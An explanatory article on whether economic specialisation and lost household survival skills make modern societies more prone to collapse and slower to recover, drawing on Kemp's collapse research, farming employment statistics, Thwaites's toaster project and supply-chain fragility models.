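# Specialisation, lost generalist skills and the resilience of societies to catastrophe

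## What is the argument that specialisation makes societies fragile?

Specialisation means that each person, firm or region produces a few things and gets the rest by exchange. Nearly everyone in a rich country lives this way. A nurse or an accountant does one narrow job and buys food, water, heat and repairs, mostly from people they never meet. Few people who live this way need generalist skills, the practical abilities (growing food, finding safe water, building, mending) that let a household or small group meet its own basic needs.

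Some scholars of catastrophe think specialisation makes modern societies more likely to collapse than earlier ones, and less able to recover afterwards. Others think it is the main reason modern societies cope with disasters as well as they do.

### Why specialisation pays

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the example of pin-making, which took about eighteen operations, from drawing out the wire, straightening it, cutting it and grinding the point through to packing the pins. In a small workshop Smith had visited, ten men shared out these jobs and together made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. An untrained man working alone could perhaps make one pin a day and certainly not twenty. The division of labour therefore multiplied each man's output at least 240 times. Smith attributed this to the dexterity gained through repetition, the time saved by not switching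 between tasks, and the machines people invent once a task is simple enough.

Making 4,800 pins a day is worthwhile only if the pin-maker can trade them for things like bread and shoes, so Smith concluded that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. He noted that a farmer in the thinly settled Scottish Highlands had to do his own butchering, baking and brewing, because there were too few customers nearby to keep a butcher, baker or brewer in business.

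Two sides can both gain from exchange even when one is better at everything. David Ricardo showed this in 1817 with an example about England and Portugal. In a version of his example, a batch of cloth takes 100 English workers a year and a batch of wine takes 120, while Portugal needs only 90 workers for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one batch of each, they produce two batches of cloth and two of wine in total. If the same 220 English workers make only cloth and the same 170 Portuguese workers make only wine, the total rises to 2.2 batches of cloth and about 2.1 of wine, so both countries can end up with more through trade.

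The gain lasts only as long as the trade does. If the ships stop, England has 2.2 batches of cloth, no wine, and no one who has made wine recently. Smith also thought specialisation harmed workers. Late in the same book he complained that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind, whereas people in societies with less division of labour have to do many kinds of work.

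### Collapse and resilience

Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, distinguishes types of collapse by which structure fails (*Goliath's Curse*, 2025). A state failure occurs when a government falls apart, an economic collapse when an economy breaks down, as in the 1930s, and a population collapse when a great many people die. Kemp reserves "societal collapse" for cases where these systems fail together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

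Other definitions are based on complexity. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on predicting collapse, identifies it by the disappearance or steep decline of features such as trade, central coordination and a single political unit holding a large territory together. What the definitions share is a fast and lasting loss of government, economic organisation and often population across a whole society. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and observes that every past state has ended, but most of them did not end in societal collapse. The Great Depression and every blackout on record also fall short of this high standard.

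Resilience is the ability to keep functions going under a shock and to restore them afterwards. Writers use the word for several abilities, which causes much confusion. In *Resilience*, Schweitzer (2026) divides it into robustness, the capacity to withstand a shock, and adaptivity, the capacity to respond to change and recover from a breakdown. For the argument about specialisation, it helps to divide adaptivity further into adapting during a crisis and rebuilding after one, because these require different things.

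If a town's flour deliveries stop, a full warehouse lets it withstand the shortage for a while. The warehouse is a buffer, which means spare stock, capacity or suppliers that can temporarily absorb a shortage. If the bakers turn to oats and potatoes, and farmers nearby change what they plant, the town is adapting. Swapping one input for another, as the bakers do, is called substitution. A society's adaptive capacity is its general ability to change what it produces, how, and who produces it. If bread disappears and the mill reopens two years later, the town has recovered. A town might have large buffers but little adaptive capacity, or the reverse.

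Schweitzer illustrates the engineering view of resilience with a bridge. An earthquake brings it down, and an outside authority decides whether to rebuild it. A single country that collapses is in a similar position, because its neighbours can send food, engineers and money. They cannot do so in a correlated shock, one that strikes many places or suppliers at once, and much of what follows depends on this possibility.

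### Kemp's argument

Kemp set out the argument in two short pieces in 2019 and returned to it at book length in *Goliath's Curse*. It begins with a fairly positive view of past collapses. In the essay for Aeon, Kemp points out that the Maya cities took about three centuries to collapse, and that some areas flourished while others emptied. The graves of ordinary Egyptians became richer after the Old Kingdom broke up, even though a provincial governor had his tomb inscribed with tales of starving people eating their children. When the state fell in Sumer, in ancient Mesopotamia, peasants escaped heavy taxes, forced labour and crowded, disease-ridden towns.

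In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp argues that collapse has such a bad reputation partly because the people who wrote about it had the most to lose. He calls this the "1 per cent view of history". About nine in ten inhabitants of the Roman Empire were rural farmers. A woman born in a Roman market town in Britain in 360 could have seen coins, soldiers, bathhouses and Latin all vanish by the time she was sixty, while a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed a change. Kemp acknowledges that some collapses brought mass displacement, violence, the end of long-distance trade and large loss of life. He also told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that part of the improvement in health after Rome fell is a "survivor effect", because labour was scarce with fewer people left and survivors could bargain for more.

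Kemp writes in *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, an article for the BBC, that collapse used to be a regional and temporary setback, after which people could often return easily to farming or foraging. Collapse was bearable because most people had this fallback, and most of them had never stopped farming.

Kemp then gives several reasons why a modern collapse would be worse. The plainest is that weapons are more destructive. People in earlier breakdowns fought with swords, arrows and the occasional gun, whereas the Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium when it fell. The threats are also larger. Climate change is global and faster than the shifts that troubled the Maya, and it might spoil the conditions for simple farming just when survivors needed it. *Goliath's Curse* adds engineered diseases and artificial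 intelligence to these threats.

The remaining reasons concern how people make their living. Modern populations depend on industrial food, water, power, transport and communications, and on the government that keeps them running. Kemp notes that New York's 1977 blackout brought arson and looting, whereas a loss of electricity in 1877 would hardly have mattered. People in industrial societies lack basic survival skills and do not even know how a zip works, because groups and institutions now hold more of the knowledge than individuals do. Collapse has tended to hit cities harder than the countryside, and more than half of humanity has lived in cities since 2007 or 2008. Tight connections between economies also let a failure in one place spread to others.

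Those connections also protect individual states. Florian Jehn, who writes about collapse research, remarks in *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), his summary of the book, that arguably no state has collapsed lastingly since decolonisation. When one fails, others prop it up, often because they profit from doing so, and a new government usually forms within years. A modern collapse would therefore require a shock that hit the whole global system at once. Smaje (2026), a writer on small-scale farming, draws a similar point from the book in *Remember David*, a mostly sympathetic review, which says that collapses have become rarer while the risk of one enormous collapse has grown. If that is right, the absence of lasting collapses in recent decades is poor evidence of safety, and nobody has observed the kind of collapse the argument is about.

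### The ladder

Kemp's BBC article sums up this argument by comparing civilisation to a shoddy ladder whose rungs drop off once the climber has stepped on them. Someone who slips near the bottom comes to no great harm, but from high enough any fall is fatal. The image reappears in *Goliath's Curse*, which has a chapter called "The Rungless Ladder". *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's 2025 profile of Kemp, takes it to mean that the fall is greater the higher we go.

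There are two parts to the ladder image. The first is height: a fall from a taller ladder is worse because a richer society has more to lose. The second is the missing rungs, which stand for earlier ways of living, such as village farming, that a collapsing society could once have fallen back on. The image works only if those ways of living really have gone.

In the 2019 article, Kemp suggests that humanity may already have climbed too high to survive a fall, because of nuclear weapons. Lost skills get only one sentence there and a short paragraph in the Aeon essay. Someone could accept the whole ladder argument and still think that specialisation has little to do with the danger, since a nuclear war would kill people with and without survival skills alike. To find out what specialisation contributes, one has to consider it separately from nuclear weapons.

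### Four claims about specialisation

Taken on its own, the part about specialisation comes to four claims.

One claim is that people in specialised economies have lost the skills to feed, water, house and warm themselves without help. Because this claim is about what individuals know and can do, a survey or a practical test could in principle check it. The zip is a slightly misleading example, since few people in any age could make every object they used; medieval peasants, for instance, did not smelt their own iron. The claim depends on whether people have lost the skills that keep a household alive.

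Another part of the argument concerns chains of dependence. Water needs pumps, pumps need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and staff, who need food. Kemp claims that long chains like this make breakdowns more likely or larger. These effects are distinct, because a network could make small failures rarer by sharing the strain and still let a big failure spread further. The Aeon essay makes a similar point about finance, where connections absorb shocks up to a point and spread the damage beyond it.

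The claim that societies have no fallback is separate from the claim about lost skills. The no-fallback claim is that people could not return to a simpler way of life even if they knew how. A city of ten million could be full of expert gardeners and still lack the land, seed, draught animals and hand tools to feed itself. Kemp told Wismayer that a return to hunting and gathering would now take "multiple planet Earths". Jehn makes the economic version of this argument, that a society cannot simply reduce its complexity when it becomes too hard to maintain.

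The last claim is that even if enough people survived the collapse, they would take longer to rebuild than their ancestors did, or would never manage it. Much of what they needed would be tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn through practice and contact with skilled workers. Survivors would have a grace period in which they could live on leftover stocks of food, fuel and tools while they learned to produce their own. The claim depends heavily on how long that period lasts compared with how long the learning takes.

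### The opposing view

The opposing view is that specialisation gives a society the means to adapt. A self-sufficient village depends on one harvest, and if it fails, the village has nothing to sell and nobody is obliged to help. A trading economy draws on many harvests in many climates. Its surplus can fill warehouses and pay for hospitals, fire brigades and agronomists, who can spend whole careers on problems that a farmer would meet once in a lifetime. It also has thousands of firms with different knowledge of materials and methods, so when one input runs short, somebody can usually find another. On this view, it hardly matters that an accountant cannot grow potatoes, because in a crisis the society needs a few people who grow them extremely well and a way to distribute them.

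Kemp concedes a fair amount of this. The BBC article says that countries on average rely less on a single type of export than they did in the 1960s and 1970s, and that a diversified economy can better withstand ecological damage or the loss of a trading partner. It adds that more skilled populations may respond better to crises and that innovation is another possible defence. Jehn's summary of the book says large states are good at storing and passing on knowledge, which also matters for recovery. The disagreement is over whether these strengths last when the exchange they rely on has failed.

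The four claims can be true or false independently, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest. City-dwellers may have lost their great-grandparents' skills but be able to learn them in a season, in which case the claim about lost skills is right but the claim about slow recovery is doubtful. Long supply chains may be quite safe in ordinary times but leave people with nothing to fall back on in extraordinary ones. Breakdowns may be frequent and large but short, because specialists repair them quickly. Likewise, the opposing view could be right about a flood or a lost supplier but wrong about a shock that reaches every supplier at once.

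## What can people no longer do for themselves?

To test the claim that people have lost basic skills, someone would have to ask a sample of adults to make river water safe to drink, raise a crop or mend a roof. Statistical agencies do not run such tests, so confident guesses can go unchecked. In Nautilus' *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Dan Brooks says that typical Toronto undergraduates dropped in Algonquin Park, a few hours' drive north, would be dead within 48 hours. That seems too pessimistic for most of the year, because the park is full of lakes and a healthy adult can live for weeks without food, though a January night might well be fatal. Rather than test survival skills directly, researchers have measured related things, such as how many people still farm and how well people understand the objects they use.

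### Who still farms

Agriculture, forestry and fishing employed 916 million people in 2023, or 26.1 per cent of the world's workers, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)*. The share was 46 per cent in Africa and 5 per cent in Europe.

Individual countries differ even more. In Burundi, 85.9 per cent of workers were in agriculture in 2021, close to the Roman Empire's nine in ten, and FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2023) puts Madagascar, Burkina Faso, Niger and Mozambique above 70 per cent. In the European Union, the share fell from 5.2 per cent in 2013 to 3.9 per cent in 2023, according to official figures in Agroportal's *Key figures on food chain*. The chart site Voronoi gives 3 per cent for rich countries as a group. Most workers in these countries also farmed a few centuries ago, as Roser (2023) notes in *Employment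 in Agriculture*.

In a country where 3 per cent of workers farm, there are about 32 other workers for every farmer, compared with fewer than three worldwide. If farmers had to teach everyone else to farm after a disaster, Germany would have far fewer teachers for each learner than Burundi. The world still has far more farmers than it did in antiquity, though. Its 916 million agricultural workers are more than ten times the population of the Roman Empire, which historians usually put at 60 to 75 million.

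Employment is an imperfect measure of skill. Our World in Data explains that these statistics count work done "for pay or profit", so they can miss families who grow food only for themselves and certainly miss people with a vegetable garden. But many farmers in rich countries are themselves specialists. Someone who grows 1,000 hectares of wheat with bought seed, fertiliser and diesel may buy all of the family's food at a supermarket. This farmer knows a great deal about soil, weather and machinery, but might struggle to grow a household's food by hand.

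A broader count of food workers also includes everyone who processes, transports and sells food. In World Bank figures reproduced in IICA's *Employment in the agri-food sector* (2024), these jobs make up 64 per cent of employment in low-income countries, 39 per cent in middle-income countries and 11 per cent in high-income countries. So most of these workers in high-income countries do not grow food.

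Small farms are the nearest modern equivalent of the peasant household. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 571 million farms, of which almost 500 million, or 85 per cent, are smaller than two hectares (about three football pitches). If each of these smallholdings supports one household of four or five people, roughly 2 to 2.5 billion people live on them. Smallholdings occupy only 9 per cent of farmland and produce about 16 per cent of the world's dietary energy, but they grow nearly 60 per cent of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to FAO. India and China together have more than half of all farms, sub-Saharan Africa has 15.5 per cent, and North America has a negligible share.

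Subsistence farmers in the strict sense, who eat what they grow and buy little, are far fewer than smallholders as a whole, and there is no reliable count of them. Many smallholders sell part of the harvest and buy food, seed or fertiliser. Knowing how to farm also does not guarantee enough to eat. FAO reports that small-scale farmers and their families make up a disproportionately large share of the 2.3 billion people who experienced moderate or severe food insecurity in 2023. It also projects that the number of farms worldwide will halve by the end of this century but rise in sub-Saharan Africa. If so, small-scale farming skills will become even more concentrated in that region.

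### Things nobody can make alone

In 1958 Leonard Read, the founder of an American free-market think tank, argued in his essay "I, Pencil" that no single person on earth knows how to make a pencil. The essay, narrated by a pencil, traces the pencil's cedar to northern California and Oregon and its graphite to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. The lead also contains clay from Mississippi, and the eraser contains pumice from Italy. Making the pencil depends on loggers, sailors, the makers of saws and rope, and the people who grow the loggers' coffee.

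Read thought it was wonderful that millions of people who had never met, most of whom did not particularly want a pencil, cooperated through prices to make one without anyone directing them. The same facts can worry someone who imagines the prices and ships gone. But his essay is about a factory pencil, and a village that could never produce one could still write things down. A burnt stick will make a mark, and in the sixteenth century people wrote with lumps of English graphite wrapped in string or set in wood.

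Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, decided to build a toaster, starting from rocks and oil, to find out how far one person could get. He explained in *How I built a toaster -- from scratch* that the idea came from a Douglas Adams novel. Its hero, a twentieth-century man stranded among people with primitive technology, expects to transform their lives, but finds that he can't build a toaster and can only just make a sandwich.

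Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials. He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. It had 404 parts, according to The Marginalian (2011). A basic toaster contains about a hundred materials, so he limited himself to iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

He smelted the iron in a furnace made with a chimney pot and a leaf blower, following a centuries-old treatise on metals. After a day and a night, he hit the result with a hammer and it shattered. He told WRVO (2011), an American radio station, that he lacked the skill for a process that was "more art than science". He then switched to a microwave oven, which broke his own rules. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* reports that he went through three microwaves and consulted a professor of mineral processing before he had enough iron. He extracted copper by electrolysis from puddle water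 he collected in Wales, and melted down Canadian coins for nickel. For the plastic, he approached BP about crude oil, then decided to "mine" waste plastic instead, which Next Nature's *how to grow your own toaster* (2009) admits some people might consider cheating.

According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, the project took nine months and cost £1,187.54. That is about 300 times the price of the original toaster. When Thwaites connected his toaster to the mains, the heating element melted after about five seconds.

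Thwaites told Machine Design, in *A toast to reverse engineering*, that he had expected smelting to be easy because "we" have done it for thousands of years. Only a small number of smelters had done it, and they had learned from other smelters. His failure illustrates tacit knowledge well, since he had written instructions and still could not judge by eye when the iron was right. It is weaker evidence about survival, because he was a beginner working largely by himself on an appliance that nobody needs, since bread can be toasted over a fire. Survivors of a collapse would also have good reason to take the same shortcuts he did, melting scrap and reusing plastic while they lasted.

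The inventors of such things have also become more specialised. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that inventors face a growing "burden of knowledge", because the more humanity knows, the more a newcomer must learn before adding anything. Inventors can study for longer, or master a narrower area and work with people who know the rest. Using records of American patents and their inventors, Jones found signs of both. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and they became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The average patent had 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 in 1999.

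Larger teams could have other causes, such as cheaper communication or a greater willingness to credit junior colleagues. The trends in age and field-switching are harder to explain that way, which makes Jones's account fairly persuasive. It has little bearing on household skills such as growing food, but if it is right, restoring an advanced technology after a disaster would require more of the right people to survive and find one another than it would have in 1900.

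### Knowing how a zip works

Kemp's zip example in the Aeon essay resembles a well-known experiment. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 devices and natural phenomena, including zips and can openers. Participants first learned to use the scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study on the same subject, they then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

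The first study involved sixteen graduate students, and later ones recruited a few dozen undergraduates each. People's average ratings of their own understanding fell by roughly one point after they tried to explain the items. People feel that they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, which Rozenblit and Keil called the "illusion of explanatory depth".

Part of the fall might be a statistical artefact, because someone who happens to give an unusually high rating the first time will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever happens in between. Wilson discusses this possibility in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* and reports an experiment that repeated the procedure after a week. The illusion was still weaker than at first, even for devices new to the participants. This fits better with people having learned something about their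 own ignorance than with random error alone.

A popular explanation is that people do not clearly separate what they know from what others around them know. Wilson cites work in which participants rated their understanding of an invented phenomenon more highly after hearing that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to obtain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work. Both mistakes are harmless while experts are within reach, but they would do damage if people failed to prepare for losing the experts because they thought they already knew enough.

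Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell little or not at all when they explained procedures, such as how to cook pasta. This result gets less attention than the others, but it is the most important one for the argument about specialisation because generalist skills are mostly procedures. A person growing potatoes has to know when to plant them, how deep, and what blight looks like, but does not need to know how a tuber forms. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that people are deluded about their practical abilities, though they did not test those abilities. People may judge themselves accurately on cooking pasta because they have done it, and may misjudge how well they could butcher a pig.

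Not understanding a mechanism is also different from depending on it. Someone who cannot explain how a zip works can use buttons, as people did for centuries before zips became common in the 1930s. The same person may understand how an electric pump lifts water to a twelfth-floor flat and still have no water when the power goes off. In a collapse, the loss of a technology matters if it meets a basic need and people have no substitute they can make or operate. Zips, toasters and pencils are poor examples by that standard.

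### Measuring a loss in progress

Nobody recorded what ordinary households in rich countries could do before they stopped doing it. Anthropologists have been better able to record such skills in places where the change is happening now. The Tsimane' are foragers and farmers in the Bolivian Amazon. *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory* put their number at around 12,000. They lived largely independently until the late 1930s and have since had growing contact with schools, traders and loggers.

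In 2000 and 2009, Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues asked a total of 1,151 Tsimane' adults about the uses of wild plants. Their paper, *Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society*, reports that the number of uses people named fell by 9 per cent among women and by 26 per cent among those living near towns, or between 1 and 3 per cent a year. If these rates continued, half of the reported uses would disappear in about 65 years among women and about 20 years among people near towns.

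It is a short period from which to project so far ahead, and another method gave a different answer. *Reinterpreting change in traditional ecological knowledge* (Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García, 2013) notes that comparisons between Tsimane' born in different decades showed no loss since the 1920s. Such comparisons rely on a single round of interviews, so they can't easily separate the effects of age from those of generation. Interviewing at two dates avoids that problem and gives better evidence for the 2000s. Both results might be right if the loss began recently.

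Researchers can also mistake the effects of their own methods for a loss of knowledge. Visitors have recorded the plant knowledge of the Chácobo, another Bolivian people, since 1911, but each expedition looked for different things. Botanists who came in the 1980s and 1990s had the impression that the Chácobo were giving up traditional medicines and household objects in favour of plants they could sell. *Research methods leading to a perception of knowledge loss* compares these studies and examines whether the decline was real. Paniagua Zambrana, Bussmann and colleagues (2017), in *Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight*, worked with Chácobo co-authors and, as their title indicates, found knowledge that earlier visitors had overlooked.

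In the literature review *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications*, Shankar Aswani and colleagues (2018) found that 77 per cent of papers from around the world reported a decline in this knowledge and 15 per cent reported that it had persisted. Most of the papers were about medicinal and other useful plants, so less is known about building, fishing or farming. Scholars who expect a decline may also choose to study places where they will find one.

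*Adult knowledge of wild plants associated with limited delayed health and nutritional benefits* (Godoy, Huanca and colleagues, 2024) followed Tsimane' families every year from 2003 to 2010 and found only a modest link between an adult's plant knowledge and later health. One plausible reason is that families who knew less about plants could increasingly buy food and medicine. If so, the study measures the value of plant knowledge while markets are working, and that knowledge could be much more valuable without them.

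### How self-sufficient were peasants and foragers?

Even in the past, people could only partly look after themselves. An English villager in 1300 bought salt, paid a miller to grind grain and took broken tools to a smith. Few households owned enough oxen for a plough team, so neighbours combined their animals. The Tsimane' are still highly self-sufficient, but *Gendered medicinal plant knowledge contributions to adaptive capacity and health sovereignty* reports that they sell rice, plantains and palm thatch, and that some of the men work for loggers and ranchers. A Londoner is far less self-sufficient than they are, but the difference is one of degree. A village that lost its smith would have had a hard year, whereas a city can last only a few days without its water supply.

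The skills of the past were also local. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people used as food. The explorers probably developed a vitamin deficiency because they left out preparation steps that make nardoo safe to live on. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. A medieval peasant moved to the Amazon might have done no better than Burke. So "generalist" is a slightly misleading word for people who knew how to meet many needs in one place, with the help of neighbours who knew the same place.

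Modern people have some general knowledge that peasants lacked. The historian William Harris estimated that well under a fifth of people in the Roman Empire could read, compared with nearly nine in ten adults worldwide today. A literate group can learn from a manual written by someone they will never meet, and arithmetic helps with rationing a store of grain until the next harvest. (Whether manuals are enough to recover a lost craft is a harder question, and Thwaites's iron is a warning.)

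Knowledge of basic hygiene may be even more valuable. Roman doctors did not know that microbes cause disease, and London's authorities were still arguing in the 1850s over whether cholera came from bad air. An office worker today who has never used a plough usually knows to boil doubtful water, wash hands before preparing food and keep latrines away from the well. These habits take little effort and would save many lives in any crisis, although boiling water takes fuel, and most people who live in flats have only piped gas or mains electricity.

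## Does specialisation make breakdowns more likely or larger?

Kemp claims that long chains of dependence make breakdowns more likely or larger. Economists have worked out when this should happen, mostly using simplified models of firms that need one another's products.

### When every part has to work

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch. It had thousands of components, and the ones that failed were O-rings, rubber seals that had stiffened in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer named a model after them. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described products that lose much or all of their value if a worker gets any one task wrong. Leaving out machinery, the equation is:

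expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who reduces every product's value by 5 per cent. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and that a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones, such as a good chef with two mediocre ones.

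Because the qualities of different tasks multiply, doing a few tasks badly can greatly reduce output. If the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting halves across an economy while every other task goes as well as before, output falls by 75 per cent, because a half times a half is a quarter. Other workers also have less reason to improve their skills, since so much good work goes into products that fail anyway.

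The same arithmetic applies to deliveries. If each input arrives 99 per cent of the time and production stops if any input is missing, a firm that needs 10 inputs can complete its product 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). A firm that needs 100 inputs can do so only 37 per cent of the time.

Few firms could survive if they completed their product only 37 per cent of the time, so firms take reliability into account when they choose what to make. In Kremer's model, workers who make few mistakes produce complicated goods such as aircraft, and workers who make more mistakes produce simpler goods such as textiles. If inputs arrive 99.9 per cent of the time, the firm with 100 inputs completes its product 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as the firm with 10 inputs and less reliable suppliers. A complex economy therefore need not break down more often than a simple one, but every link has to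 be more reliable.

Kremer adds that dividing up the same work does not in itself create more ways to go wrong. A bolt is no more likely to come loose because one worker fits the bolt and another the nut. But dividing the work does make workers depend on each other turning up. Suppose each of Adam Smith's ten pin-makers is absent one day in a hundred and nobody can do a missing man's job. The workshop stops about one day in ten, and its average output falls from 48,000 pins a day to about 43,000. Ten men working separately would never all stop at once, but together they would make fewer than 200 pins a day. The specialists still make far more on average, and if they can cover for one another, an absence only slows them a little.

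### Spare suppliers

A firm can protect itself by having two suppliers for each input. If each supplier fails 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both fail together only 0.01 per cent of the time. The firm with 100 inputs then completes its product 99 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent. If the two suppliers always fail together, perhaps because they share a port or a power line, the second adds no protection.

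Real suppliers probably fall in between. The table includes a case in which one failure in ten has a cause that stops both suppliers of an input.

| Suppliers of each input | Product complete, 10 inputs | Product complete, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 37% |
| Two, failing independently | 99.9% | 99% |
| Two, with one failure in ten shared | 98.9% | 90% |
| Two, always failing together | 90% | 37% |

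With 100 inputs, even this small amount of shared failure makes stoppages about ten times as common as with independent suppliers. A firm that counts its suppliers without checking what they have in common could badly overestimate its safety.

When inputs fail together, breakdowns can be less frequent but larger. Suppose all 100 of a firm's inputs depend on one electricity grid, which is down one day in a hundred, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The firm completes its product on 99 per cent of days with only one supplier for each input, far more often than a firm whose 100 inputs fail on different days. But when the grid fails, every other firm on it stops too, so they have nothing to lend or sell one another. Counting how often factories stop would make the shared grid look like an improvement, because the count leaves out how many firms stop at once in a correlated shock like this.

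### Rarer but larger

Trade can have a similar effect by concentrating production. If five countries each make their own fertiliser in one plant, and each plant has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent, but a single failure removes only a fifth of total production. If all five countries buy from one big plant with the same 2 per cent chance of failing, failures are much rarer but each one stops all production. The average loss is 2 per cent of production either way, but the chance of losing all the fertiliser in a year rises from about 3 in a billion to 1 in 50.

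Elliott and Jackson (2025) model international trade in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. When transport becomes cheap enough, buyers everywhere turn to the lowest-cost producer and countries specialise. This can make disruptions less likely, because there are fewer places where something can go wrong, but each one does more damage. The result resembles Smaje's point about rarer but larger collapses, although the model concerns lost output rather than the fall of governments.

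The damage also depends on how long firms have to adjust. Elliott and Jackson use the example of integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion a year. If chipmaking becomes 5 per cent less productive and everyone has time to adapt, the loss is about 5 per cent of what buyers spend on chips, or $25 billion. In the short run, firms can't find other chips or redesign their products, so a 5 per cent shortage stops production of 5 per cent of all final goods that contain chips. Final goods containing chips are worth around $5 trillion in total, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much.

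In general, the long-run loss from a missing input depends on the input's cost, while the short-run loss depends on the value of everything made with it. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined an economy in which electricity made up only 4 per cent of output. By the long-run method, losing 80 per cent of the electricity should cut output by about 3 per cent, but Summers thought it obvious that there would not be much of an economy without electricity.

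The tenfold figure is an upper limit, which applies when the shortage reaches every producer of the input and every firm downstream needs that input. The loss is smaller if some firms have another supplier or use a different technology, and it shrinks further once prices rise and the scarce chips go to their most valuable uses. But loops in the network can enlarge a shock, for example when power stations need parts from factories that need power. For small risks, the expected short-run loss also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, other things being equal.

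### Why firms keep thin buffers

Spare suppliers and full warehouses cost money, so firms have to decide how many to pay for. Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues (2017), in *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development*, model firms that make this decision and choose the complexity of their product at the same time. A producer needs τ inputs, arranges for m of them, and succeeds if at least τ arrive. The buffer is m − τ. If F is the share of all producers that are currently working, then P, the chance of success, is the chance that at least τ out of m suppliers work when each works with probability F. The producer chooses τ and m to make this as large as possible:

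payoff = P × τ^β − α × m

The number β lies between 0 and 1, so each further input makes the product more valuable, but by less than the one before. The cost of arranging one input is α. The share of producers that work then changes over time as follows:

dF/dt = P − F × (1 + ε)

The small number ε stands for fires, storms and other failures that begin outside the network. If P is high enough, the number of working producers grows over time, but if it is too low, failures spread from suppliers to customers.

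Brummitt and colleagues illustrate the model with β = 0.4 and α = 0.1. When half of all suppliers are failing, the best plan is to make something that needs one input and to arrange three suppliers for it. When every supplier works, the best plan is to use ten inputs with no spares, because a spare would cost money and never be used. A small disturbance can spread through such an economy, which Brummitt and colleagues call "rich yet fragile". If 99.9 per cent of producers are working, each new attempt with ten inputs succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Once only 99 per cent are working, the success rate falls to 90 per cent, and in the next round to 37 per cent. The model runs continuously instead of in rounds, but the direction is the same.

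Producers in the model eventually respond by choosing simpler products or adding spares, and reliability recovers. Reliability may then rise until they cut back on spares again, so the economy can go through repeated cycles. The economy falls all the way into poverty only if producers stick to their old plans for a very long time. The usual result is more like a recession than a societal collapse, and how bad it gets depends on how fast people adapt.

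At the other extreme, when F is below α, inputs are too unreliable to be worth buying. Everyone is self-sufficient, which the authors compare to subsistence farming. Failures can't spread because nobody depends on anybody else, but the economy can't become richer without more reliable suppliers. Their survey data also show that power cuts, water shortages and late deliveries are generally more frequent in poorer countries with simpler production. This is evidence against the idea that specialised economies suffer more breakdowns in ordinary times, though it doesn't prove that complexity prevents them, because poverty may cause both the simple products and the poor services.

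Drip irrigation fits the model well. It was very successful in Israel, where farmers could count on clean water at the right pressure, expert advice and spare parts. Farmers in Ethiopia and Zambia had equipment from the same company but lacked much of that support. As their systems failed block by block, many farmers in sub-Saharan Africa went back to watering through furrows, a simpler method that depended less on other people and left them better off.

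The wider evidence is weaker. According to the model, buffers should grow and then shrink as an economy becomes more complex. Brummitt and colleagues found this pattern in the stocks of materials that firms kept in 95 countries, but economic complexity accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries. Interest rates, the cost of warehouses and the types of goods each country makes could easily matter more.

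### How close to the edge?

In these examples output falls quickly once failures start to spread. In Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, it can fall off abruptly. The model concerns customised inputs such as the engine that Rolls-Royce designed for the Airbus A380, which Airbus could not simply replace with one from a catalogue. Each firm needs m such inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Any link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x, independently of the others. If a share r of suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is:

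R(r) = (1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

The chance that a given supplier is producing and the link to it works is x × r. The chance that all n suppliers of an input fail to deliver is therefore (1 − x × r)ⁿ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of getting that input, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of getting all m inputs. In a very long supply chain, firms are as likely to be producing as their suppliers, so R(r) must equal r.

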